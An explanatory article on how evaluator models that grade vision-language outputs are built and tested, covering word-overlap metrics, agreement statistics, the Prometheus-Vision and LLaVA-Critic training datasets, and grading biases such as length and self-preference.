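# Training evaluator models to judge vision-language outputs by many criteria, and the biases of grading models with models

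## What is an evaluator model, and what is it meant to replace?

An evaluator is a model that grades the outputs of other models. Researchers also call it a judge, a critic or an autorater. Some evaluators grade only text, while others grade the answers of vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. A user might show a VLM a photograph of a kitchen and ask what needs repairing, or show it a chart and ask for the trend. The reply can run from one word to several paragraphs. Developers grade these replies to compare models and train better ones. People can do the grading, but they are slow and expensive, so since about 2023 developers have passed more of it to other models. However, evaluators may not grade as people would, and they may favour certain models' answers, including their own.

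A program can easily grade a short answer, for example by comparing the number of dogs a model counts in a picture with the correct number. A long answer is harder to grade because it has no single correct wording. As Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prometheus-Vision*, it also has to both follow the instruction and be true of the image. An answer can meet one requirement and fail the other. A VLM asked for a one-sentence description may write three accurate paragraphs, or one sentence about a red bus when the bus is blue. Most long answers are partly right, and how much one invented detail should count against an answer depends on what the user wanted it for.

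### Older ways of grading

The automatic method that needs the least computation compares wording. Someone writes a top-quality reference answer, and a program measures how much its wording overlaps with that of the answer being tested. ROUGE, first developed for summaries, measures the share of the reference's words or short runs of words that also occur in the answer. BLEU, from machine translation, measures the share of the answer's word runs that occur in the reference. CIDEr, designed for image captions, gives more weight to informative words than to common ones.

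Suppose the reference is "a brown dog sleeps on the sofa". The false answer "a brown dog sleeps on the floor" contains six of its seven words, while the true answer "the puppy is napping on a couch" contains only three. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) stress in their survey, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, that none of these metrics takes the image as input. The metrics therefore cannot check where the dog is. They also reward answers for matching the reference writer's style and any mistakes in the reference.

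Lee and colleagues give the example of a Mona Lisa parody with a dachshund's head in place of the face. The VLM's answer describes the joke correctly, but the reference answer uses different words, so the ROUGE score for single-word overlap is 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their evaluator model scored the same answer 5 out of 5 for understanding the parody and generated an explanation for the score.

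The researchers chose that one picture to illustrate their point, but broader tests support it. In the FOIL test, a metric has to score a correct caption higher than a copy with one wrong word. Sarto and colleagues list accuracies of 54.6% for ROUGE, where guessing would give 50%, and about 97% for an evaluator that receives the image. CIDEr gets 85.7%, so word overlap does carry some information about short captions.

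On long captions, most of that information disappears. *VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of captions averaging over 100 words and compared how people and metrics ranked them, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On whether the caption was true of the image, BLEU scored 0.02 on one test set and −0.10 on the other, CIDEr scored 0.07 and −0.03, and human performance was 0.47 and 0.53. BLEU did better on how thoroughly the caption covered the image, at about 0.3, because it was picking up the amount of description.

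Human annotators can look at the picture, and most researchers treat their verdicts as the standard for judging other evaluation methods. Wolfe, in *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation*, calls human evaluation the definitive source of truth but also describes it as noisy and laborious. Annotators need written guidelines, meetings to settle disagreements, and continued checks that their judgements remain consistent. Matsuda and colleagues used 1,020 annotators to gather 32,246 judgements, yet their figure for human performance on caption fluency was only about 0.24. Each new version of a model also brings the expense of another evaluation, and Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, consider it infeasible to repeat human evaluation at each step of development.

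A third approach uses a text-only language model as the grader. A separate model first captions the image, and the language model then grades the answer against that caption. Lee and colleagues object that each grade needs more than one model call and that errors carry over from one model to the next. For example, if the caption leaves out a dog's collar, the grader cannot confirm a remark about it, and if the caption gets the collar's colour wrong, a correct answer loses marks. A related method, CLAIR, has a language model compare the answer with human reference captions. It scores 81.4% in the FOIL results that Sarto and colleagues list, below plain CIDEr.

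Relying on captions hampers a text-only evaluator more for some kinds of images than for others. On a benchmark with many charts and diagrams, Lee and colleagues found that the text-only GPT-4, working from captions, tracked human scores slightly better than GPT-4V, which received the images. GPT-4V did better on photographs. The usual remedy has been to use a VLM as the evaluator.

### The parts of an evaluator

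The quickest way to get an evaluator is to prompt a general-purpose model to grade. Developers make a trained evaluator by adjusting the weights of a pretrained model, the backbone, for grading. The training labels are usually judgements from a stronger model, the teacher. Prometheus-Vision, for example, uses the open model LLaVA-1.5 as its backbone and GPT-4V as its teacher.

A criterion is a stated quality on which an answer is judged, such as factual accuracy or awareness of visual style. A rubric, a term from education, lists one or more criteria and describes what earns each score. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic one breaks them down into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer names the painting. They call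 a single overall grade holistic and consider it more a forerunner of the rubric than a full example of one. An evaluator may also receive a reference answer as an example of what earns a top score. ROUGE scores an answer by its word overlap with the reference, but an evaluator can in principle recognise a good answer that shares few of the reference's words.

In pointwise scoring, the evaluator scores one answer at a time, often from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Wolfe finds pairwise verdicts more stable, though the order of the two answers can bias them. Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 comparisons per question, while pointwise scoring takes only ten scores. Some criteria suit one format better. Factual accuracy, for example, suits pointwise scoring because an answer either contains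 a factual error or does not, and it is not obvious what would make one of two error-free answers more factual.

Prompts for pairwise comparison often include instructions meant to reduce known biases. The prompt in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of evaluator VLMs, tells the model to ignore the order and length of the answers and allows it to judge both unacceptable. Human annotators use similar forms. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of evaluators, annotators compare two answers separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Each time, they can choose a tie or "I am not sure", and they explain their choice in two or three sentences.

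When developers use an evaluator's scores to train another model, the evaluator becomes a reward model. The scores shape what the other model learns to write, so systematic grading errors can lead to systematic errors in its writing. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes reward models that return only a number from those that write a critique. It also uses the term more broadly than most, to include fixed rules as well as models.

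Meta-evaluation means testing the evaluator itself. Researchers collect scores or preferences from people, treat them as correct (the human gold standard), and measure how closely the evaluator reproduces them. "Meta-evaluator" sometimes means an evaluator trained on many criteria, which can be called an "evaluator" to avoid confusion.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure for pairwise comparisons is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the evaluator's verdict matches the human one. Accuracy depends on how ties are counted. Suppose people call 20 of 100 pairs a tie, and an evaluator that never declares ties matches them on 60 of the other 80. Its accuracy is 60% with ties included, because all 20 tied pairs count as errors, and 75% with them left out. Guessing would also score higher without ties, because there are two possible verdicts instead of three, so the two figures are not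 comparable.

Pointwise scores call for a correlation. The Pearson correlation measures how nearly the evaluator's scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the human scores. With *h* for the human score of an answer, *e* for the evaluator's, and a bar for the average, the formula is

r = Σ(h − h̄)(e − ē) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(e − ē)²]

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Adding a constant to all of an evaluator's scores doesn't change the correlation, so it can hide a difference in strictness between the evaluator and human graders. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026), the evaluator ranked the models in the same order as three human annotators did but scored them about 0.1 to 0.3 points lower. This gap doesn't matter when comparing models, but it can mislead when a model has to reach a set pass mark.

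A correlation also depends on who supplied the human scores. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one evaluator's scores for text summaries were compared with those of two groups of people. Depending on the criterion, the evaluator's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the average of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at above 0.6 with those of the rest, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random, but they hardly agreed with the experts.

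Rank correlations depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. Spearman's is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Kendall's tau is based on the number of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order (P) and in opposite orders (Q). Without ties, it equals (P − Q) / (P + Q). Nine models form 36 pairs, so an evaluator that orders 34 pairs as people do and reverses two has a tau of 32/36, or 0.89. With six reversals, tau drops to 0.67. The common version for data with ties enlarges the denominator to √[(P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)], where T is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking and U is the number tied only in the second.

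Cohen's kappa applies to verdicts in categories, such as pass and fail, and corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck. Suppose that a person and an evaluator each grade the same 100 answers:

| | Human: pass | Human: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: pass | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Evaluator: fail | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.70. The evaluator passes 70% of answers and the person 60%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass an answer with probability 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 and both would fail it with probability 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, which makes a chance agreement of 0.54. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the graders actually cover:

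κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

The same 70% agreement can yield a much lower kappa. If one grader passes all 100 answers and the other passes 70, they agree on 70, but the agreement expected by chance is also 70%, so kappa is zero. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports a similar case, in which two people grading a model's mathematics answers agreed on 70% of them with a kappa of 0.00, probably because one verdict was far more common than the other. A low kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how often each grader gave each verdict.

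### Single answers and rankings

An evaluator can be tested on single answers or on whole models. To test it on whole models, researchers average its verdicts for each model, rank the models by those averages, and compare the ranking with one that people produced. An evaluator that does well on one test often does not do well on the other.

An evaluator's random errors cancel out over many answers, but errors that favour one model add up, so the more accurate of two evaluators can be the one that ranks models wrongly. If model A gives 70 good answers out of 100 and model B gives 60, an evaluator that gets a random fifth of its verdicts wrong will on average pass 62 of A's answers and 56 of B's. That is the right order, although the evaluator's accuracy is only 80%. A second evaluator makes no mistakes about A but passes half of B's 40 bad answers. Its accuracy is 90%, yet it puts B ahead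 by 80 to 70.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 48 evaluator set-ups ranked 63 language models. The evaluators that were best at judging single answers were not always the best at ranking models. Which ability matters depends on the job. A reward model has to be right about individual answers, while a leaderboard can still be accurate despite many individual mistakes if they are spread evenly across the models.

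Two studies of text models from November 2026 differ on whether rankings hold up when evaluators agree poorly on single items. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three evaluators ranked 14 models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, although their kappa on single items was only 0.53 to 0.64. These figures measure agreement among evaluators, which may share the same faults, and one of the three ranked itself two places higher than the others did. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five evaluators with human votes on 4,000 pairs of answers from nine models. They had preregistered the prediction that rankings would hold up despite poor agreement on single pairs. The median kappa was low, at 0.22, as they predicted, but tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, and its median was 0.67 when they had expected more than 0.8.

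Some of that low kappa comes from the set-up. Han and Kim excluded pairs that people had called a tie, but recorded a tie whenever an evaluator changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped, so each of those ties counted as a disagreement. Each human verdict was also a single user's vote. Neither point explains the low score of the evaluator with a tau of 0.17.

Rankings also look more reliable when the models differ widely in quality. Random errors narrow the gap between models, as they did above from ten points to six, and a small gap can vanish in a limited sample. Xu and colleagues measured the effect on AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard for text models. Tau between its length-adjusted scores and human rankings was 0.87 over all the models, but only 0.20 among pairs less than two points apart, which is about the size of the improvements that papers report on AlpacaEval.

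## How can a model be taught to apply any written criterion?

A teacher may want to know whether a model's explanations suit a ten-year-old, and an office manager may want to know whether its emails are formal enough. An evaluator that serves both has to take the criterion from its prompt. In 2023 GPT-4 could do this fairly well, but open models could not. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) tried to give an open model the same ability. They wanted an alternative because GPT-4's workings are closed, its owner can change it in ways that make old results impossible to reproduce, and, by their estimate, using it to test one family of models on 1,000 items could cost over $2,000.

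Kim and colleagues proposed training a model on many different criteria. If the criterion changes from one training example to the next, no fixed notion of a good answer fits all the labels, so in principle the model has to use the rubric. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand and used GPT-4 to expand them to 1,000, then to generate 20,000 instructions and 100,000 responses with feedback. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat on this data and called the resulting model Prometheus. On 45 test items, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4.

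Prometheus takes only text. Lee and colleagues extended its method to images. They named their dataset the Perception Collection and their evaluator Prometheus-Vision.

### A training record

Each record in the Perception Collection has five inputs and two outputs. The Mona Lisa parody, which Lee and colleagues use to show the finished evaluator at work, has the same parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
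| Input: image | The parody |
| Input: instruction | "Describe this photo in detail." |
| Input: response to evaluate | A VLM's account of a humorous, digitally altered Mona Lisa with the head of a brown dachshund |
| Input: rubric | Does the response understand the parody and compare it suitably with the Mona Lisa? A description of each score from 1 to 5 follows |
| Input: reference answer | A shorter account of a whimsical fusion of the painting and a dog |
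| Output: feedback | The response recognises the parody, describes how the dog's fur blends into the clothing, and covers the background |
| Output: score | 5 |

The five score descriptions turn the criterion into a scale. In a rubric for naming the objects on a desk and explaining their uses, a response earns 1 if it identifies nothing correctly, 3 if it recognises some objects but explains them only partly, and 5 if it covers all of them accurately and in detail.

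The same response can deserve different scores under different rubrics. In another of the paper's examples, a response about a photograph of a living room mentions the good light, a big painting and a sofa. It scores 2 under a rubric about aesthetic harmony because it does not discuss how the colours work together. It might well have scored higher under a rubric about listing the furniture.

### Building the Perception Collection

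Lee and colleagues started with 5,000 images from MS COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. They built the records in four steps:

1. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, each for a different image.
2. They prompted GPT-4V with an image and some of these rubrics as examples, and it generated three new rubrics per image, or 15,000 in all. In a further round, GPT-4V checked whether each rubric fitted its image and revised those that did not.
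3. For each rubric, GPT-4V generated two instructions, each with a reference answer that would earn a 5. This made 30,000 instructions. The prompt called for questions that nobody could answer without the image and that did not give the rubric away.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4V generated five responses, one for each score, with feedback on each. This made 150,000 responses, 30,000 per score.

Step 4 starts with a score and generates a response to match it. The prompt asked for "a response that would get a score of" 2, for example, and that number became the label. No person or model graded the response. The method is inexpensive, and it supplies plenty of bad answers, which a strong model rarely produces unprompted. The prompt also required each response to have as many sentences as the reference answer and to avoid the rubric's keywords.

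Kim and colleagues had to generate the components of each text record in stages, because the responses for different scores came out too similar when they tried to produce every component at once.

Lee and colleagues measured the word overlap between pairs of the 15,000 rubrics to show that they were varied, and found a low average of 0.31 on a form of ROUGE. But ROUGE misses cases where two rubrics express the same criterion in different words, so the number of distinct criteria is probably well below 15,000.

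### Feedback first, and equal numbers of each score

Lee and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, updating only the small network that connects the image encoder to the language model. LLaVA-1.5 and the teacher, GPT-4V, both date from 2023 and have long been superseded, so the results below show what the method added to a weak base model but are a poor guide to how well a current model would grade.

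The evaluator generates its feedback before its score. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so the score can depend on the faults that the feedback lists. If the score came first, the feedback could only justify it. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), the successor to the text evaluator, cites earlier studies in which this order brought scores closer to human ones.

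When Lee and colleagues left feedback out of training, the smaller evaluator's correlation with GPT-4V fell by an average of 0.21 across three benchmarks. They did not try putting the feedback after the score, so the experiment supports training on feedback more directly than it supports putting the feedback first.

Having an equal number of records for each score prevents an evaluator from doing well by always giving the most common score. Ordinary model answers mostly score near the top of the scale. Kim and colleagues found this in FLASK, a text benchmark, where balancing the scores cut about 67,500 graded responses to 30,000. If 70 of every 100 training responses had a score of 5, an evaluator that always answered 5 would be right 70% of the time. With equal numbers, it would be right only 20% of the time. Responses in the Perception Collection average 417 words and are about equally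 long at every score, so an evaluator can't use length to predict the score.

Removing the reference answer from the training record lowered the average correlation by 0.33, while removing the rubric lowered it by only 0.12, a small loss for an evaluator designed to follow rubrics. One likely reason is that GPT-4V generated both the instruction and the reference answer from the rubric, so they already contain much of its information. A user who writes a new rubric but keeps an old reference answer would lose that overlap.

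In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the text-only Prometheus used the criterion in its prompt. They had its 7-billion-parameter version identify false answers and toxic messages, once with its standard prompt and once with a prompt adapted to the task. The adapted prompt did not improve accuracy, which was 47.9% with it and 48.9% without it on false answers, and 77.1% and 81.2% on toxic messages. GPT-4 reached 72.5% and 94.5% on the two tasks. Huang and colleagues concluded that training had reduced Prometheus to a classifier for a single task. The test put Prometheus at a disadvantage because it required yes-or-no verdicts, so the researchers had to convert its 1-to-5 scores with a cut-off, but that doesn't explain why adapting the prompt didn't help.

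### Agreement with people and with GPT-4V

For the human test, Lee and colleagues took 15 items from each of three benchmarks with long answers and wrote a rubric for each item by hand. LLaVA-Bench consists mostly of photographs, VisIT-Bench has more charts and diagrams, and Perception-Bench contains new items they made the same way as the training data. The responses came from three VLMs answering normally, and nine undergraduates scored them. The table gives each evaluator's Pearson correlation with the human scores. The two text-only evaluators worked from captions.

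| Evaluator | LLaVA-Bench | VisIT-Bench | Perception-Bench | All 45 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-Vision 13B | 0.639 | 0.497 | 0.870 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4V | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.934 | 0.771 |
| GPT-4 (text only) | 0.389 | 0.715 | 0.818 | 0.734 |
| Prometheus 13B (text only) | 0.107 | 0.413 | 0.705 | 0.450 |

Prometheus-Vision's overall correlation was fairly close to GPT-4V's and well above the 0.489 of METEOR, the best word-overlap metric tested. The figures for single benchmarks are much less certain. On LLaVA-Bench, Prometheus-Vision's correlation of 0.639 is based on 15 items and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.87, so its lead over GPT-4V there could easily be luck.

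The LLaVA-Bench figure is also easy to misquote, because the introduction to Lee and colleagues' preprint swaps two correlations. It gives 0.786 with people and 0.639 with GPT-4V, but their results and the introduction to the published version give 0.639 with people and 0.786 with GPT-4V.

The annotators also compared the evaluators' written feedback. They rated Prometheus-Vision's feedback at least as good as GPT-4V's in 58% of 135 comparisons, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 46%.

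A larger test compared Prometheus-Vision's scores on 3,560 items from eight benchmarks with GPT-4V's scores instead of human ones. It therefore measured how well Prometheus-Vision imitated its teacher's scoring, including its faults. GPT-4V does not always give the same score twice, so the last column of the table shows how well its scores correlate with its own repeated scores. This gives a rough estimate of the highest correlation an imitator could reach.

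| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 13B, untrained as an evaluator | Prometheus-Vision 13B | GPT-4V with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (long answers) | −0.005 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| VisIT-Bench (long answers) | 0.597 | 0.574 | 0.824 |
| Perception-Bench (long answers) | 0.505 | 0.832 | 0.870 |
| OKVQA (short answers) | 0.548 | 0.653 | 0.795 |
| VQAv2 (short answers) | 0.346 | 0.393 | 0.681 |
| TextVQA (short answers) | 0.409 | 0.512 | 0.791 |
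| COCO-Captions (captions) | 0.157 | 0.508 | 0.579 |
| NoCaps (captions) | 0.111 | 0.417 | 0.638 |

Training raised the correlation on seven of the eight benchmarks, all but VisIT-Bench. Lee and colleagues nevertheless write that the trained evaluator beat its backbone on all three benchmarks with long answers, including VisIT-Bench, and it was slightly ahead there by rank correlation.

They blame the weak VisIT-Bench results on charts, diagrams and other images full of text, which LLaVA-1.5 reads poorly and which are rare in the Perception Collection. To test this, they gave the smaller evaluator the text that character-recognition software extracted from each image. Its correlation rose only from 0.662 to 0.686, and dropped to 0.653 when they also included the extracted text in training. Either the software's output was of little use or the difficulty lies elsewhere, perhaps in working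 out what the text in a chart refers to.

Prometheus-Vision also had trouble grading short answers, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the long responses in its training data. On captions, it was much stricter than GPT-4V, a difference the correlations don't show. Of 100 COCO captions written by GPT-4V, GPT-4V graded 93 at 4 or 5, while Prometheus-Vision graded only 19 that high. On NoCaps the numbers were 92 and 14. Prometheus-Vision may have been too harsh, since its training data contained as many bad responses as good ones and hardly any short ones. GPT-4V may have been too lenient towards its own captions. Nobody scored these captions by hand, so the data can't show whether either explanation is right.

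Lee and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify which of two answers people preferred, as a reward model must. Prometheus-Vision identified the preferred answer in 64% of pairs on one dataset and 61% on another, compared with 73% and 70% for GPT-4V and 50% for chance.

### Length and self-preference

Evaluators often favour long answers, so Lee and colleagues plotted the length of responses against their scores. Neither GPT-4V nor Prometheus-Vision consistently scored longer responses higher, and Lee and colleagues concluded that length bias was absent. In one example they show, Prometheus-Vision gave a score of 2 to a long, plausible response that misidentified a cartoon of the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie as one of Mark Twain.

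The plot is weak evidence because it does not hold quality constant. If the longer responses were worse, an evaluator that favoured length could still give long and short ones similar scores. Kim and colleagues ran the same kind of check on the text-only Prometheus and acknowledged that their test data included no responses designed to expose a bias towards length. A better test would add padding to a response and see whether its score rose.

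Self-preference, which Lee and colleagues call self-enhancement bias, is harder to define for a model that only grades. Prometheus-Vision has no answers of its own to favour, but it might favour those of its backbone or teacher. To test this, Lee and colleagues compared the average scores of five VLMs on two benchmarks.

On LLaVA-Bench, Prometheus-Vision gave its backbone, LLaVA-1.5, an average score of 3.00, below ShareGPT4V at 3.08 and LLaVA-RLHF at 3.14. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that evaluators do not always favor their backbone. This evidence is limited, because LLaVA-RLHF is closely related to LLaVA-1.5, and on Perception-Bench the backbone ranked second of the five models.

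GPT-4V came first on both benchmarks, scoring 3.20 and 3.42. It was probably the strongest of the five models, but it had also generated every response and every piece of feedback in the training data. Lee and colleagues say they could not tell whether it scored highest because its answers were better or because Prometheus-Vision had been trained on its output, and they left the question to later research. Human scores for the same answers would have shown whether Prometheus-Vision rated GPT-4V further above the other models than people did.

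### What responses written to order can teach

When a teacher model writes a response to match a given score, that score becomes the response's label. Five versions of an answer to the same question, written for different scores, show an evaluator how a rubric's levels differ. However, the label is accurate only if the response merits the requested score. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 grade text responses it had written for requested scores, its grades correlated with those scores at only about 0.74.

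Prometheus reached 0.86 on the same test, which suggests that it had learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes when prompted to write a response that scores a 2 or a 4. Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, on the same data. It reached 0.835 on familiar rubrics and 0.813 on new ones. If such a small model can recover the intended score, the responses probably contain fairly obvious signs of it.

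Those signs may be missing from answers that models produce in normal use. On such answers from FLASK, Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4's scores was 0.467. *Prometheus 2* reports that Prometheus's correlation with human scores on FLASK was 0.449, compared with 0.679 for a later version of GPT-4. The change from artificial to natural answers does not fully explain the lower correlations. Kim and colleagues point out that their training instructions were longer and more detailed than those in the outside benchmarks. FLASK's scores also bunch near the top, and correlations tend to be lower when scores vary less. Prometheus-Vision was tested only on natural answers, so it has no comparable figure for artificial ones.

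Two studies found that artificial errors are easier for models to judge than real ones. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared evaluators on synthetic mathematics answers and on real students' reasoning, and found a substantial gap. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, and all of them did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a model had inserted. The inserted passages sometimes read unnaturally, which may have made them easier to detect.

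The difference may be even larger for VLMs. GPT-4V generated the low-scoring responses from a prompt that included the image and a top-quality answer, so it could make them worse by leaving out details or being vague, as in the living-room example. When a weak VLM makes a mistake, such as calling a blue bus red, its answer is usually still fluent and detailed. An evaluator trained mainly on vague bad answers may give such an answer a high score.

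Making artificial errors more realistic might not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the errors inserted into multiplication problems covered nearly all of the model's own, but training on them still did not teach it to correct itself. The result may not carry over to evaluators, because grading another model's outputs is a different task from correcting one's own.

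*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a later method in which a VLM writes an ordinary answer to a question about an image and then inserts plausible false details, such as an object that is not there. The altered answer should be worse than the original, even if nobody knows how good the original was. It is also just as fluent, so the evaluator has to check it against the image. But these inserted errors may differ from the mistakes a VLM makes when it misreads an image.

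## What training data does an evaluator need?

Datasets for training evaluators differ in who supplies the labels, how many tasks and criteria they cover, whether the mistakes in the bad answers are natural, and how close in quality the compared answers are. The Perception Collection covers thousands of criteria, but GPT-4V supplied all its labels and was prompted to write its bad answers. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead collected answers that VLMs had given to ordinary questions, and it included some human preferences. One version of its evaluator uses the same backbone as Prometheus-Vision, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two datasets.

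### The LLaVA-Critic dataset

The dataset has about 113,000 samples on 46,000 images. Of the samples, 72,782 are for pointwise scoring, where the evaluator learns to output a score and a reason for it. Each of these contains an image, a question, a VLM's response, an evaluation prompt and sometimes a reference answer. The questions come from eight public datasets, which include everyday photographs, medical images, pictures full of text and choices of action for a robot. The responses come from VLFeedback, an earlier collection of answers from 12 VLMs.

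To build the training data for LLaVA-Critic, Xiong and colleagues took the evaluation prompts from seven benchmarks that already used a GPT model as the grader. GPT-4o then scored the responses and explained each score. The data covers a wide range of images and tasks but a narrow range of criteria, because it has only seven sets of grading instructions, compared with 15,000 rubrics in the Perception Collection.

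The other 40,100 samples are pairs of answers:

| Source of the pairs | Number | Who supplied the preference |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback, one answer clearly better | 20,000 | GPT-4V |
| VLFeedback, ties | 5,000 | GPT-4V |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | Human annotators |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | People who corrected a VLM's answer |

People supplied 38% of the preferences, or 13% of all the labels in the dataset. GPT-4o wrote the reasons for every pair, including the pairs that people had labelled, so the explanation for each of those is a model's guess at why a person preferred one answer.

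### Agreement with the teacher and with people

Xiong and colleagues trained the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision on this data. They first compared the evaluators' scores with GPT-4o's on 14,174 responses, using evaluation prompts seen in training but new questions. They then tested the evaluators on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with human scores and preferences for answers to 14 kinds of task, none of them in the training data. In both tests, they compared the evaluators' choices between pairs of responses with human preferences. The table gives Pearson correlations for scores and accuracy for pairs, excluding ties.

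| Evaluator | Scores: GPT-4o, familiar tasks | Scores: people, unfamiliar tasks | Pairs: people, familiar tasks | Pairs: people, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, untrained as an evaluator | 0.364 | 0.151 | 64.0% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.732 | 0.314 | 72.2% | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B, untrained as an evaluator | 0.634 | 0.287 | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 0.754 | 0.393 | 73.6% | 71.5% |
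| GPT-4o | – | 0.439 | 73.4% | 73.6% |

The correlation drops by about half from the first column to the second (from 0.754 to 0.393 for the larger evaluator). The columns differ in both the tasks and the source of the correct scores, so either could explain the drop.

On the unfamiliar tasks, the correlation between GPT-4o's judgments and people's was only 0.439. An evaluator that copied GPT-4o perfectly would get the same figure, so the 72-billion-parameter evaluator had little room to improve by imitating its teacher more closely. The smaller evaluator fell further short of that figure, probably in part because the tasks were new to it.

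The pairwise results suggest that the new tasks reduced performance only modestly. People supplied the correct verdicts in both settings, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points for the smaller evaluator and 2.1 for the larger one. Most of the drop in the correlations therefore probably comes from the difference between GPT-4o's scores and human scores. Xiong and colleagues did not compare LLaVA-Critic with GPT-4o on the unfamiliar tasks, which would test this directly.

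Small differences on this benchmark call for caution because GPT-4V's correlation was 0.490 in the benchmark's original paper but 0.424 in Xiong and colleagues' rerun.

### More data or a better backbone

Xiong and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter evaluator, version 0.5, on a smaller dataset of 53,000 samples from fewer sources. The full dataset has more than twice as many samples, but training on it raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.312 to 0.314. The correlation with GPT-4o's scores rose from 0.712 to 0.732. Accuracy at comparing pairs of answers improved more, from 67.5% to 68.9% on unfamiliar tasks and from 69.2% to 72.2% on familiar ones, perhaps because the full dataset has almost four times as many training pairs. Xiong and colleagues conclude that an evaluator needs large and diverse data. Their figures support this for imitating GPT-4o and comparing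 answers, but barely for matching human scores.

The backbone made a bigger difference than the choice of dataset. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the correlation with human scores was 0.158 before any training as an evaluator, 0.213 for Prometheus-Vision and 0.228 for LLaVA-Critic. Both datasets helped, and the gap of 0.015 between them is small enough to be chance. It could also reflect the training settings, which each team chose for itself. When Xiong and colleagues used the LLaVA-Critic data to train LLaVA-OneVision 7B instead, the correlation reached 0.314.

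Before this training, LLaVA-OneVision was no better than LLaVA-1.5, with a correlation of 0.151. Xiong and colleagues found that it often gave almost everything the same judgment, such as a 6 on one benchmark and a tie on another. Such a model may be able to distinguish better answers from worse ones even if its scores don't reflect this. If so, training on graded examples would mainly teach it to use the scale, and its ability to read images would come from the backbone.

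The format of the labels matters too. Training on pointwise samples alone gave a correlation of 0.311 and an accuracy of 66.4% on pairs, while training on pairs alone gave 0.249 and 65.9%. An evaluator can derive a comparison from two scores, but you can't tell from a preference alone whether both answers are good or both are bad. The pointwise set was also larger, which may explain some of its advantage. Training on both formats, including tied pairs, gave the best results, at 0.314 and 68.9%. The Prometheus-Vision evaluator, trained only on single answers, could not follow the prompt for comparing pairs.

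### Human labels and model-written labels

Labeling long answers about images by hand is slow. For *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 annotators and eight experts worked for two months on about 30,000 questions. They scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked them, and explained their reasons in writing. This produced 120,000 ranked pairs. The 9,575 questions that called for long answers about images took over eight minutes each on average, or more than 1,270 hours in total.

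The hourly cost of human annotation depends on the expertise required. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of evaluators on pairs of answers, offered its expert annotators $250 an hour because some questions required college-level knowledge of one of 30 subjects. At that rate, eight minutes of work costs about $33. Model labels are far cheaper. Xiong and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could provide the preference labels for three full rounds of training another model for about $690.

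Zhang and colleagues paid for human labels because they found that models missed small differences between answers. *VA-Judger* (2026), which describes an evaluator for generated video with sound, reports the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 200 pairs of clips of similar quality, Gemini agreed with people on only 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. The developers therefore kept Gemini's labels for easy pairs and had people label all 9,146 hard ones.

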